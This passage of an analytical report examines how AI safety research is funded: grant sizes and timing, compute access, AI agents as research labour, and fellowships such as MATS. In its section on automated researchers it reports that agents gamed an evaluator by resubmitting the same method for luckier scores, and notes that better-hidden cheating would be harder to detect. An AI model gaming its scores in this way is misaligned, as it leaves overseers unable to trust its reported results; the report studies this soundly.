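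| UK postdoc | 1–3 years | about £52,000 | Estimate: £40,000 salary plus 30 percent for pension and taxes |

These figures are low. American private universities charge much more than $16,000 for tuition, and machine-learning postdocs often earn more than the biomedical minimum. The British student's cost also excludes research expenses and the higher fees that many universities charge foreign students.

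Even so, many grants are large enough to train someone. At these rates, four years of a British doctorate cost about £103,000, so a £200,000 grant could pay for one student's degree and most of a second. But the grant ends long before the degree is finished, or the funder's rules exclude students.

### What the funders offer

AISI ran two small grant schemes before the Alignment Project. The Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI security and safety at universities and nonprofits worldwide (*Grants*). The Systemic Safety grants offered up to £200,000 for research on protecting hospitals, markets and other parts of society from AI-related failures.

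AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) describes these as exploratory awards whose results would help AISI choose larger projects for a second phase. AISI had not announced the terms of that phase, so a professor couldn't promise a new employee that the work would continue. AISI told shortlisted applicants the result in mid-December 2024 and wanted detailed budgets by 9 January, and British universities close for Christmas in between.

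AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists the leaders of 20 projects chosen from more than 300 applications. Universities led 17 of the 20, and AISI expects results over 12 months. Three Oxford academics lead one project, on AI agents that operate computers, so they share at most £200,000. A grant of that size pays for part of several people's time, or for one postdoc and some expenses.

Schmidt Sciences makes larger and longer awards. According to its website, its 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, both for one to three years. A separate call on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, offered $300,000 to $1 million for one to three years, according to a University of California, Santa Cruz notice, *Open call* (2026). Schmidt Sciences also manages a joint call with the Cooperative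 AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems interact. That call, described in the foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, offers up to $1 million for one or two years.

| Scheme | Size | Length | Overhead | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), 2025 technical call | $50,000–$5M | 6–24 months for a single project | No limit set in the call | Salaries, computing, new professors' laboratories, organisations |
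| AISI Challenge Fund | £50,000–£200,000 | Agreed for each project | Under separate cost guidance | Research that would not otherwise happen |
| AISI Systemic Safety grants | Up to £200,000 | About 12 months | Research-council rules for universities | Exploratory work; up to 30% can go to partners abroad |
| AISI Alignment Project | £50,000–£1M | 6–24 months; 4–6 if AISI pays | None, 20% of labour costs, or a calculated sum | Staff, including students, but only during the project |
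| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Up to $1M, or $1M–$5M+ | 1–3 years | At most 10% | Students, postdocs, engineers, equipment, computing |
| Cooperative AI Foundation joint call | Up to $300,000, or $300,000–$1M | 1–2 years | At most 10% on Schmidt-funded projects | Research on groups of AI systems |
| National Science Foundation CAREER award | At least $400,000 in computer science | 5 years | University's negotiated rate | A new professor's research and teaching, in any field of science |

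AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes training and development because AISI expects teams to have the necessary skills already. Grantees can pay doctoral students for work on the project, but AISI says it doesn't intend to cover a full four-year degree. These rules make sense for funding research by an established team, but they do little to enlarge the field.

The CAREER award shows that length alone isn't enough either. At a 55 percent overhead rate, $400,000 over five years leaves $258,000 for research, or about $52,000 a year. That is slightly less than one student costs at the fellowship rate in the earlier table.

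Grants from a new American government scheme may be no longer than philanthropic ones. The National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA set up *AI Forge* in 2026 to support university work on interpretability, robustness and the control of AI systems. The grant-listing service Granted AI (2026) reports one-year awards of roughly $750,000 to $3 million, though it is a third party and the terms may change. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions in the summer but no active projects.

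### What a spring award buys

Suppose an American professor hears on 1 April that she has won a grant for one full-time researcher. The university and the funder take two months to complete the paperwork, and the grant runs for one year from 1 June.

She can't use the money for a new doctoral student. Applications closed in December, and the next students arrive in September of the following year, three months after the grant ends. If she hires a postdoc instead, the search takes three months and the visa and notice period another three. The postdoc arrives on 1 December with six months left and spends two of them learning the project, which leaves four months for research. A student or postdoc already in the laboratory could start on 1 June and lose perhaps one month changing subject.

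With a three-year grant, the new student arrives after 15 months and has 21 months of funding left. If she spends half her time on research in her first year and all of it after that, the grant pays for the equivalent of 15 months of full-time research.

| Who does the work | Research months from a one-year grant | From a three-year grant |
|---|---|---|
| New doctoral student | 0 | 15 |
| New postdoc | 4 | 28 |
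| Current student or postdoc | 11 | 35 |

A postdoc who costs $81,000 a year before overhead costs $90,000 with Schmidt Sciences' 10 percent overhead. Under the one-year grant, six months of employment costs $45,000, or about $11,250 per productive month, compared with about $8,000 under the three-year grant. The one-year figure is optimistic, since few good candidates would move to another country for a six-month job.

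Spending a short grant on existing staff adds less than the full 11 months of work, because the student would have done some research anyway, perhaps on the same subject with someone else's money. If half of the work would have happened without the grant, the grant adds only five and a half months. But it also frees other money, which the professor may use to admit a student in the next cycle. That works well in a laboratory with several overlapping grants, but a new professor with one grant has no other money to free.

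The month of the award affects how much research a grant buys. If the same professor hears about her award on 1 October, her grant starts on 1 December, as doctoral applications come in. The student arrives nine months later, and a three-year grant buys 21 months of the student's research, six more than the spring award. A one-year grant still buys only about six weeks.

Schmidt Sciences' trustworthy AI call closed on 17 May 2026, with decisions due in the summer, which is too late to recruit students starting that September. The interpretability call had almost the same timing. The joint call with the Cooperative AI Foundation closed on 8 August, with decisions due in autumn, so its winners could recruit from the students who apply in December. Some funders avoid the problem by taking applications all year. The Foresight Institute has four deadlines a year for its *Secure AI Grant* and aims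 to decide within eight weeks, so a professor who applies by 30 September can expect an answer in late November.

AISI cut the longest wait for a Challenge Fund project to start from 30 weeks to 12, not counting the time needed to sign the agreement. Under the original terms, which AISI (2025) published in March, each of the two decisions could take 12 weeks, and the project would start within four weeks of signing. AISI later reduced these limits to four weeks for each decision and two weeks for the start. Both totals include two weeks for revising the proposal. The shorter wait helps a team that is ready to begin, but a new postdoc still takes six months to arrive.

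Universities also have to spend the money before they receive it. AISI first planned to pay Challenge Fund grants only when the project ended, but changed to monthly payments after applicants complained. Under its example funding agreement, a grantee claims a month's costs by the tenth working day of the next month, and AISI pays within 30 days of approving the claim. AISI might not reimburse September salaries until mid-November. A large university can manage that easily, but a small nonprofit spending £20,000 a month could be owed £50,000 by then.

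### Grants too large for one laboratory

A laboratory can also receive more money than it can use. Suppose a professor can supervise four doctoral students and two postdocs. They would cost $374,000 a year at the American rates above, and with another $150,000 for computing and travel, the laboratory would spend $524,000 a year. A $5 million award over three years leaves $1.5 million a year after a 10 percent overhead charge, enough for nearly three such laboratories.

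The professor can't solve this by hiring more people without running into the limits on supervision described in the previous section. Her other grants also already pay for some of the six. Her spending will be lowest in the first year, before the new students arrive, and highest near the end, when she should be finishing the project. She can spend much of the difference on computing if the research needs it.

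Schmidt Sciences seems to have anticipated this, because it prefers proposals from several professors and laboratories. For its larger awards, it gives priority to projects that are a main focus of the professor in charge, which discourages professors from adding a $5 million project to a full schedule. Collaboration causes its own delays, though. Schmidt Sciences prefers to pay one lead university, which makes separate agreements with the others, and says this usually gets the money to researchers faster. But the lead university has to manage every partner's spending and reports.

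The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023, has made awards on a scale closer to that of a single laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, four of them universities, that share more than $5 million, an average of roughly $460,000 each. The organisation that first ran the fund announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, an industry body, took over the fund. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

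### Why funders prefer short grants

Open Philanthropy told applicants in 2025 that several AI systems might be released that year, a few weeks or months apart, each the most capable yet. It also thought it prudent to prepare for AI systems that could automate most knowledge work within a few years. A student's three-year plan to study one model's weaknesses could be obsolete before she finishes her courses. Short grants also limit the damage from a poor choice, because the funder can stop paying for a project that is going badly. This matters more when staff investigate each grant less.

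How far this justifies one-year grants depends on how likely later research is to come too late. If, as assumed earlier, there is a one-in-three chance each year that the following year's research won't matter, the 12 productive months in a postdoc's second year are worth eight of this year's months. Keeping the postdoc for that year costs $90,000, or $11,250 for each of those eight months, the same as the funder paid per productive month in the first year. A third year is worth about five months, at almost $17,000 each. A funder that thinks the one-year grant is worth making should therefore be willing to make it for two years, even under this pessimistic assumption.

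The same assumption makes the case for funding new doctoral students much weaker. The 15 months of research from the three-year grant are worth less than eight months of research done this year, and the student will still need another three or four years of funding to finish her degree.

Academics need secure funding to take on doctoral students and postdocs. A department that admits a doctoral student usually expects to support her until she graduates, so if a grant ends before then, the professor has to find the money elsewhere. Postdocs have other offers, including jobs at AI companies, and a short contract puts off those with the best alternatives. Professors therefore have good reason to use short grants for expenses they can stop at any time, such as computing, travel and part of an existing researcher's salary. This supports research but may not increase the number of safety researchers.

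Some of the conflict arises because funders treat a commitment to a person as a commitment to a plan. A funder can promise three years of salary and let the laboratory change its subject as models change. Schmidt Sciences goes partway: its money is flexible, and it intends to support large projects for about three years. But it pays for them through one-year gifts and doesn't guarantee the later ones, which depend on progress. One questioner asked whether this meant a professor could offer only one-year contracts. Schmidt Sciences did not deny it, but said it could pay several years in advance for particular posts where a university or the law requires this, as in France.

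Basic research is also a problem for funders who want results soon. Open Philanthropy wanted ideas that might still work for systems far more capable than people, and acknowledged that such research often takes many years to produce usable techniques. A project of six months to two years can begin that work, but completing it requires further funding.

### Making the money fit

The cheapest remedy is to let the grant start when the researcher does. AISI said it would accommodate later starts in the Alignment Project where possible, including for new professors who were still hiring. In the example, a one-year grant that began when the postdoc arrived on 1 December would fund ten productive months instead of four, for the same $90,000 the funder had already agreed to spend.

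A no-cost extension, which gives the lab more time but no more money, can have the same effect if the funder promises it at the start. Schmidt Sciences decides on extensions case by case and doesn't guarantee them. A professor who gets one in May can keep a postdoc for longer, but she couldn't have offered the extra time when she advertised the job the previous summer.

For renewable grants, the funder could promise a final year of pay to anyone whose project it stops. If it stopped one project in five, the guarantee would cost an average of $18,000 for each postdoc costing $90,000 a year. Professors could then offer two-year contracts from the start, since every postdoc would be paid for a second year whether or not the project continued. The funder could still stop a failing project early, but it would save less money.

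British research councils protect students more thoroughly by funding them separately from the project. In 2026 UKRI, the body that runs the councils, advertised a laboratory for fundamental AI research with an initial research grant of 18 months and a training grant of six years. UKRI pays up to 80 percent of the full cost of the research and up to 100 percent of the training. If the laboratory does badly at its review, UKRI can end the research funding while students still have money to finish. The scheme isn't for safety research, but a safety funder could copy the arrangement on a much smaller scale. However, a funder that expects advanced AI soon would be paying for years of work that it thinks may come too late.

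Open Philanthropy's start-up packages for new academics fit the academic calendar unusually well because applicants could ask for one while still looking for a professorship. A new professor who knows before she arrives that she has money can recruit students in her first admissions cycle. But universities also pay for start-up packages, so some of a funder's money may replace what a university would have spent.

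Professors could also use grants to buy themselves out of teaching. Suppose a course takes 150 hours a year and the department charges $30,000 to find someone else to teach it. A trainee needs five hours a week for 50 weeks, or 250 hours, so the buy-out frees enough time for 0.6 of a trainee and costs $50,000 per place. That is more than the previous section's $33,000 per place for a good research manager, but much less than the $200,000 for one who can take over little. Departments plan their teaching months ahead, so a spring award may be too late for the autumn timetable.

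Hiring outside the university is often faster. A fiscal host is a charity that receives money and employs people for a project without its own legal organisation, usually for a fee. If a host could hire an engineer in two months, the one-year grant in the example would provide eight productive months, twice as many as with a university postdoc. AISI already expects to pair independent researchers with organisations that can manage their grants. A host may also protect a project if the professor moves, because AISI ends its agreement when a grantee changes university. Fiscal hosting suits engineers and experienced researchers better than beginners, since a host can't award a doctorate and may find it harder than a university to sponsor a visa.

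## Compute, model access and AI agents as research labour

A laboratory can start using new compute (processors and time on them) within weeks, while a new researcher often takes months to arrive. Funders who lack researchers to support might therefore hope to spend more on compute, but the amount a project can use depends on its research question. Some safety research also needs model access that nobody sells.

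### What different kinds of research need

Many safety questions concern how a finished model behaves, such as whether it will help someone plan a crime. Researchers can study these questions by sending the model messages through an interface and paying the company for the text the model processes. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what heavy use costs. The researchers allowed an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, $3,000 of credit for six days' work, and it spent less than half of that in each of their two main trials.

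Researchers usually need a model's weights, the numbers set during training, to look inside the model or alter it. Some companies publish these weights, and researchers can run the open-weight models on their own graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Work on small models is cheap. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, retrained models of 2 billion to 7 billion weights in about 30 minutes each on a single GPU.

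The University of Utah paid $2.15 million for ten servers with 80 high-end GPUs, according to the SCI Institute's *U Supercharges AI Computing Power with New GPUs*. If each GPU is busy half the time for four years, the hardware costs $1.53 per GPU-hour (one GPU working for one hour). Adding a rough allowance of $1 for electricity, space and staff brings this to about $2.50, the price used in all the calculations below. Each half-hour run then costs $1.25. Renting from a commercial cloud can cost much more, and *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) calls it "prohibitively expensive" for leading-edge research.

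Retraining large models, or training several new ones to compare them, needs far more compute. The British government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered each project between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, worth $125,000 to $3.5 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

Some questions require access to models that a company hasn't released. Chen and colleagues worked on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, before it had gone through most of the company's alignment training. An outsider couldn't have bought access to that version. Chen was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so the closest equivalent to a price for access is the cost of a fellowship or a job at the company.

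A hypothetical one-year project with one researcher might combine the three kinds of work that money can buy:

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 1 year | $200,000 |
| Model use through an interface | 10 agent runs at $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Experiments on small open-weight models | 4,000 half-hour runs | $5,000 |
| One larger training project | 50,000 GPU-hours | $125,000 |
| Total | | $360,000 |

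Compute and model use make up 15 percent of the budget without the training project and 44 percent with it. A project of 1.4 million GPU-hours would raise their share to 95 percent.

### What universities have

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs running all year provide about 35,000 GPU-hours. That is plenty for the small experiments in the example, but the training project alone would take 17 months on those four GPUs.

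Universities differ widely in how much computing power they can offer researchers. Harvard's Kempner Institute can offer nearly 400 advanced GPUs for a single project. The University of Chicago's *AI Cluster* (2026) lists 158 GPUs for its computer scientists, only 14 of them H100s, the chip on the list best suited to large training runs. The University of Pittsburgh's research computing centre, CRCD, reports 542,690 hours of GPU jobs in the 2026 financial year, less than half of what a single British project could have requested.

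It is less clear how much a lack of compute harms research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers using more compute received more citations. But strong groups attract both compute and citations, so the correlation doesn't show what extra GPUs would do for an ordinary laboratory. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by studying papers at leading language-processing conferences. A shortage of compute probably limits which questions academics can study, especially about large models, more than it lowers the quality of their work overall.

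### Shared computing schemes

Governments and at least one nonprofit give researchers free computing time. The main American scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024 and has supported over 800 research projects, according to the National Science Foundation. Britain's equivalent is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, runs a smaller cluster for safety research.

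| Scheme | What it lends | Wait | Time to use it | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR research award | Time on public and company systems | Up to 3 months, then 1–3 weeks to set up | 12 months | Users must be in the US |
| NAIRR start-up award | Time on one system | Review within 2 weeks | Up to 3 months | For testing and small projects |
| AIRR Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | About 1 month | 3 months | UK only; partly a lottery |
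| AIRR open access call, 2026 | 50,000–1.4M GPU-hours | At least 5 weeks after the deadline | 6 or 12 months | Priority to AI for science |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | Time on 256 GPUs | Not published | Not published | New outside users need a Schmidt Sciences grant |

NAIRR suits safety researchers fairly well because its focus areas include the interpretability, security and trustworthiness of AI. The application is under three pages, but Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, tell researchers to apply only when they are ready to start. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) has $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations centre for the scheme, but this money is for coordination and user support, not a large new stock of GPUs.

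Britain's AIRR has much more concentrated computing power. Its Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, which could provide almost 48 million GPU-hours a year running constantly. The open access call offered 8 million of these, enough for five or six of the largest projects. It prioritised fields such as fusion, materials and medicine, so a safety project had to fit under the broad heading of AI for scientific discovery. Safety projects fit the small Gateway awards more easily. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* lists resistance to adversarial attacks as an example of a suitable topic.

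Demand for free computing is high. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that British startups asked for over 67 million GPU-hours in three months, enough to occupy all of Isambard-AI for 17 months. In Australia, Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power* reports that one scheme received requests for 1.4 times its GPU capacity. But applicants pay nothing for what they request, so these figures are better evidence of what people would like than of what they could use well.

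The Center for AI Safety's cluster could deliver about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year on older chips. It has a support team, and researchers have used it for dozens of papers, including well-known work on bypassing models' safeguards. The center says on its application form that it is not accepting applications, and on its website that it accepts new outside users only if they hold Schmidt Sciences grants for safety research. A professor doing the same research with Coefficient Giving money couldn't get in.

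These schemes also clash with university hiring. To use 10,000 GPU-hours in three months, a team has to keep between four and five GPUs running day and night. UKRI won't let winners defer the start. If a professor wins a Gateway award in June, the computing time will expire before a new postdoc who starts in December can use it.

### Credits and cash

Much of the support for computing comes as credits that can be spent only on one supplier's services. They are worth less to a laboratory than the same amount of cash because they usually expire and can't be moved to a cheaper supplier. The supplier can also stop offering them. By January 2026, NAIRR listed Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud services as "on pause". A safety researcher who depends on credits from the company whose models she is testing may worry about losing them if her results are unwelcome.

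Credits can't pay an engineer either. Suppose a laboratory plans experiments that need $60,000 of compute and $40,000 of engineering. A cash grant of $100,000 would cover both, but $100,000 of credits would leave the laboratory with more compute than it needs and no engineer. If its students could do a fifth of the work, it would use $12,000 of the credits. Another $40,000 in cash would let it use the other $48,000 that the experiments need. A funder with little cash could therefore do a lot of good by paying engineers at laboratories that already have credits.

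AIRR's rules are based on the assumption that using compute requires other spending. A small company can receive compute worth at most 70 percent of the cost of a feasibility study, so if it received $25,000 worth, it would have to find at least $10,700 for everything else.

Universities can also delay the use of credits. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI or the computing to run it. Six didn't state how long the access would last. In eight or nine, she found no clear way for winners to use the award as intended without some further step by the university. That count includes unclear cases, and the two AI-assisted readings behind it often disagreed about individual programmes, so it doesn't show that most awards are held up.

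She also says her own university required a review of even free AI tools. When she asked to use a 25-person workspace she had won, she had received only an automatic ticket 18 days later. Eighteen days is a fifth of a three-month award, though it isn't long for a university committee.

### Whether compute limits spending or absorbs it

A lack of compute limits some researchers, such as an academic with only four GPUs who wants to study large models. A funder with money left over can spend it on compute without needing new people.

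Suppose a researcher works 1,600 hours a year and needs 20 hours to design each experiment and check its results. She can run 80 experiments a year. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, she spends $10,000 a year on compute if each experiment takes 50 GPU-hours, and $1 million if each takes 5,000. Her time limits the number of experiments but not their size, so a field that runs large experiments can absorb a hundred times as much compute funding with the same staff.

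Larger experiments are worth the extra money only if they teach the researcher enough to justify it. Chen and colleagues found their training methods on small models, and the best ones still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The most advanced commercial models are much larger than that, so some questions need big experiments. But a researcher who can get most of the answer for $125 should have a good reason to spend $12,500.

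After paying Abramovitch's 1,400 safety workers, a billion-dollar budget would have $720 million left. Spending that on compute would give every worker 23 or 24 GPUs running all year. If only half of them do technical work and the GPUs go only to that half, each would have 47, about twelve times what the typical academic in the 2024 survey could use. A funder could easily spend that much on compute, but it might not raise the field's absorptive capacity, because nobody has shown that the field has enough good large experiments to justify it.

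### Anthropic's automated researchers

AI agents could do more for absorptive capacity, because they can do some of the research themselves. The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues tested whether agents could find ways to correct ten known failures in AI models. The failures included deception, flattery of users, invented facts and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

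For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short description of it, trained a small open-weight model and received a score from a separate evaluator. The agents shared their results and could build on one another's code. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use test data, and another copy of Claude checked their code before each run.

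The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark (a standard test):

Share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The agents had three to five benchmarks per failure and tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed on each. With two benchmarks, closing 40 percent of the gap on one and 10 percent on the other gives 20 percent. If either share is zero, the mean is zero, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on a single test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

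The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untreated model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the longer simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for the humans.

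Chen and colleagues rightly "do not treat this as a direct comparison". The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could test a method and improve it. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of 3 points in their scores, the luckiest would look about 8 points better than it was. Luck on that scale can't explain a 65-point difference, but the agents' chance to revise might. Nobody has run a comparison in which people can also test and revise their ideas.

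Anthropic put the agents' cost at about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a human researcher. A full search with five agents would cost $960, plus about $190 for the training runs, or roughly what Anthropic would pay one person for eight hours. An earlier Anthropic study cost more, at $18,000 for 800 hours of agents' work, or $22.50 an hour, according to Jengar (2026) in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*. The code is public, and an independent repeat would be valuable because Anthropic sells the model that did the work and employs some of the researchers.

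### Where the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a harder kind of task, based on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. An agent running on the same Claude model had six days, the $3,000 of credit and access to GPUs to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

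They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken GPU systems and running hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven colleagues who forecast this had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, gave up on them too early and settled for weak negative results. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also stopped with more than half of their credit unspent, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped.

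Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approaches. A run on one of the questions with a different company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with newer models, which could do better.

The two studies are compatible because their agents had different tasks. Chen's agents could see from a score, within an hour or so, whether an idea had worked, and people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and did so badly. Chen and colleagues found that starting an agent from a human idea didn't improve its results, but that probably holds only where a reliable score exists, because agents can use the score to recover from a poor starting point.

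### How many people agents still need

AI agents already do much of what a junior researcher or engineer would do on tasks where results can be scored reliably. They need no visa and can start on the day a grant arrives. They also make credits more useful, since a laboratory can't pay an engineer with credits but may be able to use them to run an agent that does some of the engineer's work.

AI agents don't absorb much money. If a researcher could set up and check two of Anthropic's searches a week for 46 weeks, the agents and their computing would cost about $106,000 a year, or about $514,000 at the higher price of $22.50 an hour. In the first section's example, the lower figure would raise the people limit from $70 million to $107 million. The greater benefit is that each researcher gets more done, which could bring more projects above the funding bar.

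People then become the limit when the work has to be checked. Chen's agents produced 1,601 methods, and reading about each one for an hour would take a person about a year of full-time work. With a benchmark, people need to examine only the best few, but someone has to build the benchmark and make sure it measures the right thing. Agents may also cheat on it. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating on 39 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same one in the hope of a luckier score. An agent that tried harder to hide its cheating would be more difficult to catch.

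Open-ended work is much slower to check. Kirgis and colleagues say that expert grading takes days per paper, which is why they studied only two. Suppose a researcher spends 225 days a year grading papers written by agents, at three days each. She can grade 75 papers, which cost $225,000 to produce at $3,000 each. Her $200,000 salary brings the total to $425,000. If she could otherwise have written two good papers a year, at $100,000 each, the agents need to produce at least four or five good ones among the 75 to be better value.

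That is a success rate of only 6 percent, which better models might well reach. But she has to judge the papers very accurately. If she wrongly approves one bad paper in 20, she will accept three or four bad papers along with the four or five good ones. AI reviewers could help, but in Kirgis's main trials the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. Since both papers were bad, nobody knows whether it could recognise a good one.

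Agents therefore reduce the need for people who run experiments and increase the need for senior researchers who can choose questions and judge answers. These researchers were already scarce, and they learned their judgement partly by doing the work that agents now do. If cheap agents led supervisors to take on half as many trainees, the field in the earlier example would have 132 supervisors after five years instead of 205.

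## Whether fellowships add usable research capacity

Funders who want more safety researchers mostly pay for fellowships, whose organisers hope employers will hire the fellows afterwards. A fellowship takes far less time than a doctorate, and the mentor commits to weeks of supervision instead of years. Whether it increases the field's absorptive capacity depends on where the fellows go next and whether they would have got there without it.

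### MATS from application to placement

MATS grew out of the student project that Coefficient Giving backed with $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Hazell quotes Berger as saying that MATS now takes around 100 people per cohort, admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. In 2026 MATS began running three cohorts a year.

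*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS application data, describes how the programme chose its summer 2026 cohort. About 2,200 people applied. A language model removed those who clearly fell short and scored the rest against written criteria. About 600 people could then apply to individual mentors or small groups of mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted. MATS made offers to about 120 people, 5.5 percent of applicants, and put another 63 on a waiting list.

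Applicants for experimental research received a combined score. *Where do MATS alumni go*, a companion to the selection analysis, gives the formula:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS first multiplied the research mark by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant with marks of 8 for research, 6 for technical skills and 7 for soft skills would score 7.15 with directly relevant experience and 5.55 with distant experience. Discounting less relevant experience makes sense for a 12-week project, but it counts against people from other fields, who are probably the least likely to enter AI safety without help.

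MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 cohort on 6 September 2026, planned to send its last offers by mid-November and starts the programme on 19 January. Fellows therefore start four and a half months after the deadline, whereas a new doctoral student can take more than a year to arrive. According to MATS's *Winter 2026*, research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week to plan projects and get stalled ones moving. In spring 2024, MATS gave 36 fellows another four months, and 75 percent of them published a paper, a forum post or code.

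In late 2025 MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. That is too low, because the programme's website lists a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for compute, which come to $43,200 before housing, meals, travel and staff. MATS has also advertised up to $16,000 of compute a month for technical fellows, or about $48,000 over the programme. A full cost of $60,000 per fellow is therefore a cautious guess.

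The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows:

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| 2026 | about 120 | about 100 | 1.2 |

MATS needed five times as many mentors to train about twice as many people as in winter 2023–24, although several mentors sometimes share a group of fellows, which explains some of the fall in fellows per mentor. The programme has grown by adding mentors rather than by asking each one to do more. It had plenty of candidates in 2025, when 115 people offered to mentor 98 fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*.

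### Other programmes

Anthropic runs its own fellowship, in which fellows spend four months on projects proposed by its researchers. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Over 65 percent have published work from the fellowship, and over 35 percent of those in past cohorts have joined Anthropic full-time. The company pays for the programme, so it uses no philanthropic money. Its mentors might not otherwise have trained outsiders. The fellowship also lets Anthropic try out possible employees. OpenAI began a pilot fellowship for outside researchers in September 2026.

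Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the five-month Astra Fellowship. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* reports that over 80 percent of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Some of them are at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and others are at METR and government institutes, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. An opportunities listing, also called *Astra Fellowship*, gives a monthly stipend of $8,400 and about $15,000 a month for compute, or about $117,000 per fellow over five months.

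Cheaper programmes reach more people. SPAR took about 300 people in one round, roughly three times the size of a MATS cohort. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* explains that remote, part-time, unpaid programmes are easier to expand. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026). She found that BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, had raised $35 million. BlueDot claimed that a quarter of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but it didn't define such a role or publish the number of graduates behind the figure.

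| Programme | Length | Intake | Money per fellow | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | About 120 per cohort, three cohorts a year | $19,200 stipend, $24,000–$48,000 compute, housing and meals | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Over 200 since early 2025 | Stipend and about $60,000 compute | Over 35% joined Anthropic |
| Astra | 5 months | Not stated | $42,000 stipend, about $75,000 compute | Over 80% of first cohort in full-time safety jobs |
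| SPAR | Part-time | About 300 in one round | No stipend | Not stated |
| BlueDot courses | Short | Not stated | Not stated | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months |

An online course that taught AI alignment in 2022 cost £440 per student, less than a fiftieth of what a MATS fellow costs. It is hard to tell which is better value, because the same person may take a BlueDot course, then join SPAR, then become a MATS fellow, and all three organisations can count the eventual job as their own success.

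### Many applicants and some empty places

Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. Some of them will have done a fellowship before. If that share is about 12 percent, as it was among the alumni Chris Clay traced for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, about 1,750 to 2,200 will be newcomers. That is still more than the 1,100 to 1,400 people in public counts of the field.

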